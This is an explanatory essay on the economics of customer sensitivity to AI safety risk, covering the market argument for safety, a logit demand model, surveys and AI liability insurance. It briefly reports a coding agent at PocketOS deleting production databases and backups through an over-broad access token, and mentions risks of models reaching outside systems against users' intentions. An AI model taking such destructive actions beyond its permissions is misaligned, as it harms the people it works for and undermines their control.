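# What makes customers more or less sensitive to the safety risks of AI models

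## What it means for a customer to be sensitive to AI safety risk

A customer's sensitivity to an AI model's safety risk is how much their demand for the model falls when the risk rises while price and quality stay the same. The safety risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Models sold by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves, and they can do harm through errors, misuse, or actions that nobody authorised.

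Customers' sensitivity to safety risk determines the commercial reward for making AI models safer. If customers abandon a risky model or will buy it only at a discount, a company recovers part of what it spends on making the model safer. Otherwise, it needs another reason to spend the money, such as the law or the convictions of its staff. Four conditions strongly affect how sensitive customers are: the stakes of the use, how visible safety audits are to buyers, public attitudes to AI risk, and whether a safer alternative exists.

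Suppose a tax advice model gives one user in 10,000 an answer that costs that user $5,000. The risk is an expected loss of 50 cents per user. If a new version doubles the chance of the error, the risk rises to a dollar, and customers' sensitivity is how much their use or willingness to pay drops in response. Neither may drop at all, because demand can respond only to perceived risk, the risk that buyers believe the model carries, and few users would learn that the error rate had changed.

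Customers show their sensitivity to safety risk through purchases and cancellations, which are their revealed preferences. Surveys mostly record stated preferences, or what people say they would choose, and the two can differ widely. People who worry about AI are not necessarily sensitive in this sense. Someone may expect AI to end badly for humanity and still pay for a chatbot every month, because they worry about the technology as a whole and cancelling one subscription would not change its course. Sensitivity also differs from trust in a company, since a customer may leave a provider over its politics or advertising when the model's risks have not changed. Support for regulation is compatible with low sensitivity too, because a person who thinks individual purchases achieve nothing has good reason to want rules that bind every seller.

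### Who the customers are

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists individuals, private companies and public institutions among the consumers of AI systems. These customers differ in how much they pay and how much the seller would lose if they left.

Many individuals use a free plan, so the provider loses no revenue directly when they leave, though it may lose some later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people try its model Claude on their own and then press for it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Sensitivity measured in dollars therefore depends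 heavily on a few procurement departments.

Some businesses use a model for their own work, and others build products on it to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that each offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the provider of the underlying model may escape notice. Governments also buy models, for offices, courts and armed forces. Because they regulate the sellers too, dissatisfied governments can respond through regulation as well as by switching providers.

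### Who bears the harm

Some harms from AI fall on the buyer, such as a wrong answer that spoils a tax return or a leak of a firm's confidential files. Others fall on third parties, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake intimate image or a company whose network an AI agent breaks into. Society at large would bear others, such as an epidemic that began with AI-assisted weapons work or a general loss of trust in what people read online. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, a summary of the S-1, includes examples of all three: hackers who steal users' personal data, models that gain access to outside systems against the user's intention, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

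Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who neither sold nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure could injure the people in the car, which its owner chose to buy, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Their AI example is software that courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A biased estimate hurts the accused, who did not buy the software.

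Demand should respond most to harm to buyers, because they bear it themselves, usually notice it, and can escape it by choosing another product. Harm to a third party affects the buyer only to the extent that it leads to guilt, bad publicity or legal liability. Harm to society is spread across so many people that the buyer's own share is tiny. If a failure cost a country of 300 million people $3 billion, the average loss would be $10 per person, and a buyer who considered only that $10 would ignore nearly all of the damage. One buyer's refusal would also do little to prevent the harm, since everyone else could still buy the model.

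The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. It adds that many harms from AI affect people who neither buy nor sell the product. For example, victims of non-consensual intimate images suffer psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product.

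The S-1 has the same gap. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. This imbalance is to be expected, because securities law requires companies to disclose the risks to shareholders. Harm to other people belongs in such a document only when it could lead to a lawsuit, a new regulation or a lost customer. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, but that duty does not depend on what its customers do.

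### When safety looks like a defect

The definition of sensitivity holds quality fixed, but safety and quality are hard to separate in a real product. Training that reduces false statements makes a model both safer and more useful, and buyers will pay for it without calling it safety. Refusals, by contrast, can look like poor quality, because a chemist with a legitimate question gets no more help from a model that refuses to answer than from one that is unable to. Use restrictions, the contract terms by which a provider forbids certain uses of its model, can look the same way to a buyer who wants one of those uses, such as a defence ministry.

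Sensitivity can be negative, meaning that demand rises along with risk. In the strict sense, only a customer who wants the risk itself fits this description, such as a fraudster looking for the model that is easiest to misuse. An honest customer who is inconvenienced by a safety measure that protects other people is far more common. If the provider removes the measure, that customer may buy more despite wanting only the convenience.

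In 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep customers' traffic for 30 days on its most capable models, including Fable 5, to detect sophisticated misuse, which may be visible only across many requests. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their proprietary data would break privacy rules, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. Anthropic changed the policy less than three months after the launch. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company had promised not to train its models on the data, and that it spent hundreds of hours working out an alternative with customers.

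These customers responded to the risks they faced themselves. The retention rule lowered the risk of a cyberattack on third parties but raised the buyer's own risk of a leak or a breach of privacy law. Under the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider. It adds that eligible customers have no data retention at all on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the scheme reaches them. Commercial pressure therefore removed a safety measure for that period.

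The redesigned measure may count as quality. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, one customer says it can now use AI in parts of its business that had been off limits, because the data stays within its own environment. Anthropic chose that statement for its own announcement, so it is weak evidence of what customers generally think. It is also uncertain how much the original rule reduced sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention among the reasons Anthropic's revenue grew by only 45% in the third quarter, after much faster growth before, but he also lists several unpopular models and a strong new one from OpenAI.

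### The market argument for safety, premise by premise

Economists have long argued that markets reward safe products. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, take the argument from the law and economics literature and ask how well it carries over to AI. Laid out in steps, it needs four things to be true of buyers:

1. They stand to lose from an unsafe product, and so prefer a safer one.
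2. They can find out which products are safer.
3. They act on what they know.
4. They have a safer product to turn to.

If all four premises hold, a company with a dangerous product must cut its price or lose sales, and its reputation also suffers. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore gains by investing in safety. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, it would invest exactly as much as is best for society. Each of the four conditions introduced at the start determines whether one of these premises holds.

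Whether buyers prefer the safer model depends on how large the loss would be if the model failed in their particular use, and how much of that loss they would bear. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses has far more to lose than someone who uses one to draft birthday messages. Liability law can raise the buyer's or the seller's stake by making them pay for injuries to third parties. Askell and colleagues doubt that it can do so fully in AI, because a very large harm may exceed what any company or insurer can pay, and future generations cannot sue. Bengio and colleagues add that responsibility is spread across the model developer, the application builder and the user, so a victim may struggle to show whose choice caused the damage.

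Knowledge of which model is safer depends on audit visibility, meaning how far safety audit results reach buyers in a form they can understand, compare and trust. Buyers need audits because AI safety is close to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. If one model fails disastrously once in a million questions and another fails ten times as often, a user who asks each 1,000 questions has a 99.9% chance of seeing no disaster from the first and a 99% chance of seeing none from the second. The user would learn almost nothing from experience about which is safer. Askell and colleagues compare such users to an airline passenger who would like to assess the cockpit software. They note that people could wait for accidents to reveal the difference, but this would expose the public to those accidents.

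Developers know more than buyers about what safety problems arose in development and how a model did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this information stays undisclosed. But developers may not know enough either, because neural networks, the mathematical structures inside these models, are hard to interpret. An overconfident company can also underinvest in safety in good faith.

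Experiments suggest that buyers who cannot see quality go wrong in two ways. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), participants decided whether to rely on AI systems drawn from a pool of good and bad ones. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure steered them away from the bad systems. Buyers may also stay away altogether. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language models played both the expert and the customer. Under rules that in theory allow experts to commit to honesty, no simulated customer ever approached an expert. Most experts set prices that gave them an evident reason to provide less treatment than the customer needed, and customers preferred not to buy. Language models are a doubtful stand-in for human customers, though earlier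 experiments had also found that such rules often fail to sustain a market.

Customers with good information may still respond to it badly. Participants in the experiment with the mixed pool handed too little work to the AI even when they had full disclosure. Public attitudes matter here because a buyer who thinks of AI risk as science fiction may ignore a bad audit, and a frightened buyer may turn down a model that would have served them well. Askell and colleagues assume that customers respond rationally. Of the four premises in their argument, their survey of weak points examines this one least.

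The last premise depends on what alternatives customers have. A company that reaches the market first can create switching costs, which are the money, time and lost work involved in moving to another provider. Askell and colleagues count these among the rewards of being early. Customers may also have few distinct models to switch to. Bengio and colleagues write that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and that even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities. A buyer who cannot tell the providers apart may give up on AI rather than change supplier. Anthropic describes a similar effect in its S-1, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, where it warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful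 company is then harmed by a careless rival's accident, and the rival shares the benefit of the careful company's precautions.

Even if buyers respond to safety as the argument requires, the company that makes the AI model may not receive the full benefit. Tsoy analyses a single provider that sells to several competing businesses. Each business's unit cost is a + b/nᵝ, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures the cost of imperfect safety and β determines how fast additional data reduces it. A safer AI model lowers that cost, so businesses will pay more for access, but they bargain over the fee and the provider keeps only a share φ of the gain. If φ is one half, the provider charges a flat subscription, 10,000 of its data points are worth only 100 of a customer's own, and the customers also do some safety training themselves, then by Tsoy's formulas the provider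 collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. Competition among the customers, by contrast, generally leads them to invest more than the joint optimum. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that additional safety investment never makes an AI model less useful, which the retention dispute suggests is optimistic.

Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress against rivals without similar constraints. Askell and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work because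 it expects the others to. They think drug makers, who also gain from being first, have probably not raced in the same way because regulation, liability and market forces together make a drug company bear more of the cost of its own failures.

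## How stakes, audits, attitudes and alternatives combine in one purchase

In a real purchase the four conditions operate together, and a weakness in one can cancel the strength of the others. The logit model of choice, a standard tool in economics, is a simple way to show how they interact. The version here uses invented figures for illustration, so it cannot predict how many customers a real company would lose.

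### The logit model of choice

The economist Daniel McFadden applied the logit model to travel in 1971. He explains in Access Magazine that travel choices are discrete, because a commuter takes either the car or the bus. Tastes differ, so a higher fare makes some people switch but not others. The fare therefore changes the probability of each choice in a predictable way.

McFadden's team tested the method on BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The team forecast 6.3%, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden concedes that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

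Researchers already use the logit model for AI markets. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) applies it to users choosing between AI model providers, and one version gives extra weight to providers with a strong reputation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses it to calculate sales in experiments on how AI agents set prices.

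### From safety risk to market share

Suppose that each buyer chooses between two AI models, A and B, and an outside option, which is to do the work without AI. The value of an AI model to the buyer over a year, in dollars, is

V = quality − price − w·L·R

L is the loss if the AI model fails, and w is the share of that loss that the buyer bears or cares about. R is the perceived chance of a failure during the year. It leaves out the size of the harm because L already covers that. A clinic that would pay for a tenth of the damage and doesn't care about the rest has a w of 0.1. If it cares about its patients' losses as much as its own, w is 1.

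Kumar (2025), in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, describes the buyer's cost in nearly the same way. He adds the price to the AI model's error rates, after multiplying each rate by how much that kind of error costs the buyer. Kumar assumes that everyone knows the error rates. Real buyers combine what an audit tells them with what they already believed, and a simple formula for this is

R = (1 − k)·m + k·x

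The buyer's prior belief, m, reflects public attitudes to AI. The audit result, x, is the chance of failure that the auditor found, and k is audit visibility, from 0 to 1. If k is 0, the buyer never sees the audit or does not believe it, and relies only on m. If k is 1, the buyer adopts the auditor's figure. If k is 0.5, a buyer who expects a 3% chance of failure will act on 2% after an audit that found 1%.

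In the logit model, each option's market share is proportional to exp(V/μ), where μ measures how much tastes vary. If μ is $10,000 and A becomes $10,000 more valuable while B stays the same, the ratio of A's buyers to B's grows by a factor of about 2.7. When μ is small, even a slight advantage wins most buyers because they see the products as near substitutes, but when μ is large, many stay with a product they like for other reasons. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts McFadden's 1974 proof that shares take this form if buyers' unobserved tastes vary independently between options and follow a particular probability distribution.

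### How demand responds when one product becomes riskier

Sensitivity to safety risk is the proportional fall in A's demand for each unit by which its true risk rises. It follows from three steps:

1. If the audit is accurate, a one-unit rise in A's true risk raises x by one unit, and so raises perceived risk by k.
2. This lowers A's value to the buyer by w·L·k dollars.
3. Each dollar of lost value reduces A's share by a proportion (1 − s)/μ, where s is A's share at the start.

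The factor (1 − s) appears because A's share is its own exponential term divided by the sum of the terms for all the options. When A's term shrinks, the sum shrinks too, which softens the fall. Multiplying the steps together gives

proportional fall in demand per unit of true risk = (w·L·k/μ)·(1 − s)

*Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) gives the matching result for prices, with the same factor of (1 − s). Each extra unit of risk therefore affects demand exactly as a price rise of w·L·k dollars would.

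Because the terms multiply, demand does not change if any one of them is zero. This happens if failure causes no loss, if the whole loss falls on strangers the buyer does not care about, if no buyer sees the audit, or if s is 1, which means every buyer is committed to A. Even with a good audit, x keeps its old value if the company later makes the AI model riskier, so demand does not change until the next audit.

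The formula does not include the prior belief m, so a bad audit result adds the same amount to perceived risk even when a frightened public starts from a higher level. Public attitudes can still affect the response if, for example, worry about AI makes people care more about harm to others, which raises w, or pay more attention to audits, which raises k.

### A worked example

In this example, μ is $10,000, A and B each start with 45% of buyers, and the other 10% use no AI. A's true risk then rises by one percentage point. Except where the table gives other values, buyers bear the whole loss (w = 1) and audit visibility is one half (k = 0.5), so A's perceived risk rises by half a percentage point.

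| Case | A | B | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Marketing copy, L = $20,000 | 44.8% | 45.2% | 10.0% |
| Clinical triage, L = $2 million | 23.1% | 62.9% | 14.0% |
| Triage with k = 0.05 | 42.5% | 47.0% | 10.4% |
| Triage with w = 0 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Triage, perceived risk up half a point for both A and B | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.2% |

For a company that writes marketing copy, half a point of extra risk costs $100 a year on average, much less than the variation in tastes. For a clinic that uses AI for triage, deciding which patients need care most urgently, the same extra risk costs $10,000, and A loses 49% of its buyers. The formula gives 55% because it is exact only for small changes.

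When audit visibility falls to 0.05, A keeps nearly all of its triage customers despite the stakes. The result would be the same if visibility stayed at 0.5 and buyers bore only a tenth of the loss, since 0.1 × 0.5 equals 1 × 0.05. Sales figures alone therefore cannot show whether customers stayed because they did not know about the risk or because others would bear most of the loss.

A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a serious failure is also very large. If A's true risk rose by one in 10,000 instead, a triage customer's average loss would rise by $200. With audit visibility at one half, the customer would perceive $100 of that, and A would fall only to 44.8%, as it does among the copywriters. High stakes produce a strong response only if the risk changes enough to make a meaningful difference to the expected loss.

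Customers' sensitivity can affect prices as well as sales. A could keep its triage customers by charging them $10,000 less, in which case the extra risk would reduce A's revenue. Kumar's analysis allows for such price changes between two competing sellers, with every buyer having to choose one of them. In this analysis, when buyers differ only in how much they mind errors in general, the more accurate seller charges twice as much as the other.

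Kumar also distinguishes two kinds of error, using the example of AI that screens job applicants. A small research lab fears a bad hire, while a large technology company fears missing a strong candidate. If two sellers are each better at avoiding a different kind of error, Kumar finds that each earns more by extending its lead and loses money by catching up on the other kind. Catching up makes the two products more alike, which drives prices down. By this logic, a seller whose product rarely misses an emergency but raises many false alarms would have no commercial reason to reduce them, even though its customers would benefit.

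### Risks specific to one firm and risks shared by the industry

When only A becomes riskier, most of the customers it loses go to B. When the perceived risk of both rises equally, neither offers an escape from the other, and buyers can leave only for the outside option. The fall in each product's share is then scaled by the outside option's share, s₀, instead of by (1 − s):

proportional fall in demand per unit of shared perceived risk = (w·L/μ)·s₀

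In the example, s₀ is 0.10 and (1 − s) is 0.55, so a small change in a shared risk has less than a fifth of the effect of the same change in a risk specific to A. With the half-point rise in the last row of the table, A and B each lose about 15% of their buyers if they share the risk, while A loses 49% if the risk is specific to A.

If buyers could not do without AI, a shared rise in risk would not affect demand. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) describes the equivalent property for prices, that a uniform shift leaves every choice unchanged when there is no outside option. The size of the outside option is therefore important. If 30% of triage buyers used no AI at the start and A and B had 35% each, A and B would each lose about 34% of their buyers after the same shared rise in risk. Economists often guess the size of the outside option. Bugni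 and colleagues cite a survey of 29 papers in leading journals, 24 of which relied on ad hoc assumptions about the outside option or the size of the market.

After an accident at A, B gains customers if buyers blame A alone, but loses them if buyers conclude that AI in general is unsafe, which is the danger Anthropic describes in its S-1. In the triage example, if buyers also attributed to B half of the extra risk they see in A, B would still grow, to 50.7%. B would shrink only if they attributed more than about 73% of that extra risk to it.

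Some harms, such as an AI-assisted epidemic, would reach people whether or not they bought anything. A buyer who fears such a harm faces nearly the same danger with A, B or no AI, so the term w·L·R lowers the value of all three options by nearly the same amount and almost cancels out of every share. The demand model therefore predicts that people who dread an AI catastrophe will respond only to the tiny part of the danger that their own purchase adds.

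### The value of a good audit

Suppose A and B are alike except that only A publishes an audit. Buyers judge B's risk by their prior belief m, and A's by (1 − k)·m + k·x. The difference in perceived risk is k·(m − x), which is worth w·L·k·(m − x) dollars to each buyer.

Public pessimism therefore raises the value of a favourable audit. If triage customers expect a 2% chance of failure, an audit with a visibility of one half that finds a 1% chance is worth $10,000 to each of them and raises A's market share from 45% to 69%. If they expect a 4% chance, the same audit is worth $30,000 to each. Most buyers would then give up on AI without the audit, leaving A and B with 7% of the market each, but the audit raises A's share to 60%.

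Even after publishing a good audit, a careful company still has no reason to spread alarm, because the rise in pessimism reduces its share from 69% to 60% of the market. Its lead over B grows, but total demand for AI shrinks.

The same expression is negative when x is greater than m. If the public thinks AI is safer than it is, even the safest company may lose sales by publishing an accurate audit, and every company may prefer not to publish one. The demand model leaves out that buyers may take a company's silence as a bad sign, which would give companies a reason to publish.

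### Where the demand model is likely to go wrong

The demand model assumes that buyers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average loss. It therefore treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as a $20,000 cost. A large hospital group might do the same, but if a $2 million loss would bankrupt a small clinic, the clinic should pay more than $20,000 to avoid the risk. The model understates that clinic's sensitivity.

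For much larger losses, the error can be in the opposite direction, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a clinic with $5 million causes $500 million of damage, it can bear at most 1% of the loss. A larger L would not increase the clinic's own loss, so its owners have no reason to respond to it unless they care about the victims. If the harm is the death of a large part of the population, no dollar figure for L has a clear meaning.

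Buyers may also ignore small probabilities. A risk-neutral buyer would respond equally to an added 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 billion and an added 0.5% chance of losing $2 million, because both have an expected cost of $10,000. Many people would round the first probability to zero. McFadden writes that perceptions control choices and are especially volatile when the alternatives are unfamiliar, when the choice requires thinking about probabilities, or when some features are hidden from direct attention. All of this applies to the safety of AI models.

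He adds that people often adopt protective rules that keep them from straying too far from their own interests. A hospital that buys only from an approved list follows such a rule. As risk rose, its demand would stay constant until the product came off the list, then drop to zero.

The demand model also assumes that each buyer makes a single choice and that the same party chooses, pays and bears the loss. Neither assumption always holds. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 79% of ChatGPT's paying users pay out of their own pockets, but only 28% of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot are personal, and an employer or school provides the rest. The person who signs the contract for an employer or school may never see the errors. Many customers also use several AI models, as an article from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business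 (2026) advises while the market is unsettled. They can move risky work from one model to another without cancelling anything.

Finally, the logit model assumes that customers who leave A switch to the other options in proportion to those options' shares. In the triage example, 82% of them go to B and 18% stop using AI. Rodríguez illustrates the weakness of this assumption with the classic "red/blue bus" problem. Suppose that half of all travellers take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue one. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers will probably take the red bus, but the logit model predicts that two thirds of them will take the train. Similarly, customers who leave A because of its safety record will probably look for the safest alternative, even if a less safe one is more popular. Economists often reduce this problem by letting tastes vary systematically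 between buyers, so that the customers who care most about safety move towards the same products.

Other evidence suggests that the outside option, buying none of the products, may attract more of the customers who leave a product than its market share implies. When *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a hypothetical 25% price rise, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor and 14.5% said they would stop using AI. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026), which allows for buyers who limit their attention, finds a larger shift to the outside option. For every 100 points of market share that a product lost after a price rise, the outside option gained 139 on average, so rival products lost share as well. The standard logit model put the gain at 94. The estimates for individual products were unstable, and they concern prices rather than safety.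 But if inattentive buyers respond to bad news about safety in the same way, a company could lose customers after a rival's accident even though its own product is no riskier.

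## Stakes: how large the loss is and who bears it

In the demand model, a larger loss makes buyers respond more strongly to a rise in risk. But higher stakes make buyers more sensitive only if a failure causes a large loss, the buyer bears that loss, and the buyer foresees it when choosing a model. Each of these conditions fails in some common uses of AI.

In some uses, a failure does little harm. Kumar notes that people who use AI for creative writing may have a completely different tolerance for hallucinations (invented answers) from people who use it to diagnose a disease.

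An AI product's failure can harm people who did not choose the product. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the case of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which says that Google's AI Overview, a summary of search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company claims that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 because customers cancelled their contracts, and it wants more than $110 million in damages. The people who read the false summary had much less at stake. In military use, too, the people harmed by a failure may have had no part in the purchase.

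PocketOS, a software company, chose its AI product and bore the loss, but evidently did not foresee it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the agent used an access token with too many permissions. A company that expected such an accident would probably have restricted the agent's access.

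### What people want from AI when the stakes are high

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested whether the setting changes what people want from an AI system. They ran a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They assigned each person to one setting, which was medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank's assessment of a loan application, or education. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems. Each system had four traits from a list of 11, which included privacy, fairness, transparency and sustainability. The trait closest to safety was non-maleficence, or avoiding harm.

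Overall, participants cared most about privacy, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm came fifth, but its importance depended heavily on the setting. Suppose two systems are identical except that one is designed to avoid harm and the other to promote solidarity, the trait participants valued least. The published coefficients imply that roughly 57% of people would choose the first system for medical care, but only about 51% would for a loan application. In the loan setting, people cared most about fairness, perhaps because applicants fear an unjust refusal more than an injury.

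Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their choices. Only 8% belonged to the "safety conscious" group, which gave avoiding harm nearly three times the weight of any other trait. Their regression implies that this group made up about 17% of people in the medical setting and 4% in the financial one. The largest group, 47% of participants, had almost no preference between the traits beyond slightly favouring responsibility. This group was about as large in the medical setting as in the others, so high stakes made only a minority care much more about safety.

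Carroll and colleagues suggest that the indifferent group trusts institutions to oversee AI. The pattern could also appear if many participants found the choices tedious and picked almost at random. The weight participants gave to avoiding harm differed more between Australian and Chinese participants than between the medical and financial settings. Because the systems had no prices and did not differ in quality, the experiment does not measure how much money or performance anyone would give up for safety.

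In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice. Each person rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they said how much of it they would want an AI agent to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), and how much they would pay for the service as a single purchase.

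| Area | Average amount to delegate (0–4) | Median single payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

The two ends of the table fit the idea that people are more careful when the stakes are high. In mental health, 32% of respondents wanted the agent to do nothing, compared with 10% in travel. The domains in between fit less well, because respondents were as reluctant to delegate creative work as medical tasks, although bad creative work does little damage, and they were more willing to delegate their finances than either. One reason is that people enjoy doing some things themselves. Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives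 less fulfilling wanted less of it.

Trust in the AI agent was the best predictor of how much a respondent would delegate. One extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of about 0.47 in delegation. After adjusting for the other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no association between delegation and concern about privacy, the task's effect on the respondent's own long-term well-being or identity, or its effect on people the respondent cared about.

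This is only weak evidence that stakes do not matter, because the analysis in effect compared tasks within the same area of life and at the same level of trust. If people distrust an agent because a mistake would be serious, holding trust constant hides the effect of the stakes. Trust was lowest in mental health, the area where people delegated least.

The survey also measured how much people would delegate at the level of risk they currently perceive, not how they would react if the risk rose. Someone who would never discuss their mental health with an AI model can't cut back on doing so when the model becomes more dangerous. Very high stakes can therefore keep a market small without making its remaining customers especially sensitive to risk.

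Many respondents wanted an agent to do much of the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted an appointment-booking agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Checking an agent's work lowers the chance of harm, but customers who do this still buy from the provider. They can therefore take high stakes seriously without giving the provider any commercial reason to make its model safer.

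### Who pays when a business builds on someone else's model

Hospitals, banks and law firms usually have more to lose than an individual user, but their requirements for AI vendors may protect only themselves. For example, those that turned down Anthropic's most capable models because of its data retention rule gave the company no extra reason to reduce harms to other people.

Liability can shift the loss from those harms to the business that chose the AI product. AI Central cites the case of Air Canada, whose customer service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement discount that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. The ruling moved the loss from the passenger, who had no say in which chatbot the airline used, to the airline, which could choose a better one.

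Whether a business can then recover its money from the model's provider depends on their contract. In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced indemnities, or promises to cover specified losses, for business customers facing copyright claims over the output of the providers' models. A copyright indemnity does not cover a clinic's losses when a patient receives the wrong dose. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* advises businesses to combine protections in their AI vendor contracts with insurance, technical safeguards and compliance programmes.

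Businesses could long assume that insurance would cover much of the remaining loss. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this "silent AI" coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, the usual cover for claims by third parties. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest of these excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI.

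Many businesses still have cover for AI losses. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that the new standard exclusion is optional and argues that traditional policies should still pay for many of these losses. AI Central reports that AIG, another large insurer, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI and some fraud that uses deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people).

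Under the new cover, a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for damage caused by intruders, so they may not pay when a company's own agent deletes its data, as one did at PocketOS.

National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that takes notes during medical consultations and invents a critical detail. The doctor misses the error, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and professional liability insurance should pay. If the note had instead triggered a prescription automatically, with no human decision, it is less clear that the insurance would apply. Hospitals that give AI more autonomy may therefore carry more of the risk themselves.

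In the demand model, insurance lowers w, the buyer's share of the loss. Suppose clinics care only about their own costs, and their insurers would pay all but $200,000 of a $2 million claim. Their w is then 0.1, and model A in the earlier triage example would keep nearly all of its customers after becoming riskier, instead of losing about half. Insurers could therefore make policyholders much more sensitive to safety by excluding AI losses.

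This requires customers to notice. *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that business owners may think they are renewing last year's insurance when the new policy excludes or limits AI claims. These businesses would bear more of the loss without changing what they buy. Insurance can also make customers more sensitive to safety risks if the premium depends on which AI product they use, because a safer product then saves them money every year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often price AI policies after testing how likely the product is to make errors.

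AI developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in making the danger look large, but the available cover falls far short of their estimates. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, limits its policy for errors by AI models to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

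Insurers particularly fear a single fault in a widely used model. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims caused by an error at one AI provider. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers exclude such events. If one occurred, thousands of businesses could be left with losses that neither their insurer nor their provider was able or obliged to cover.

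### How the cost of accidents turns into spending on safety

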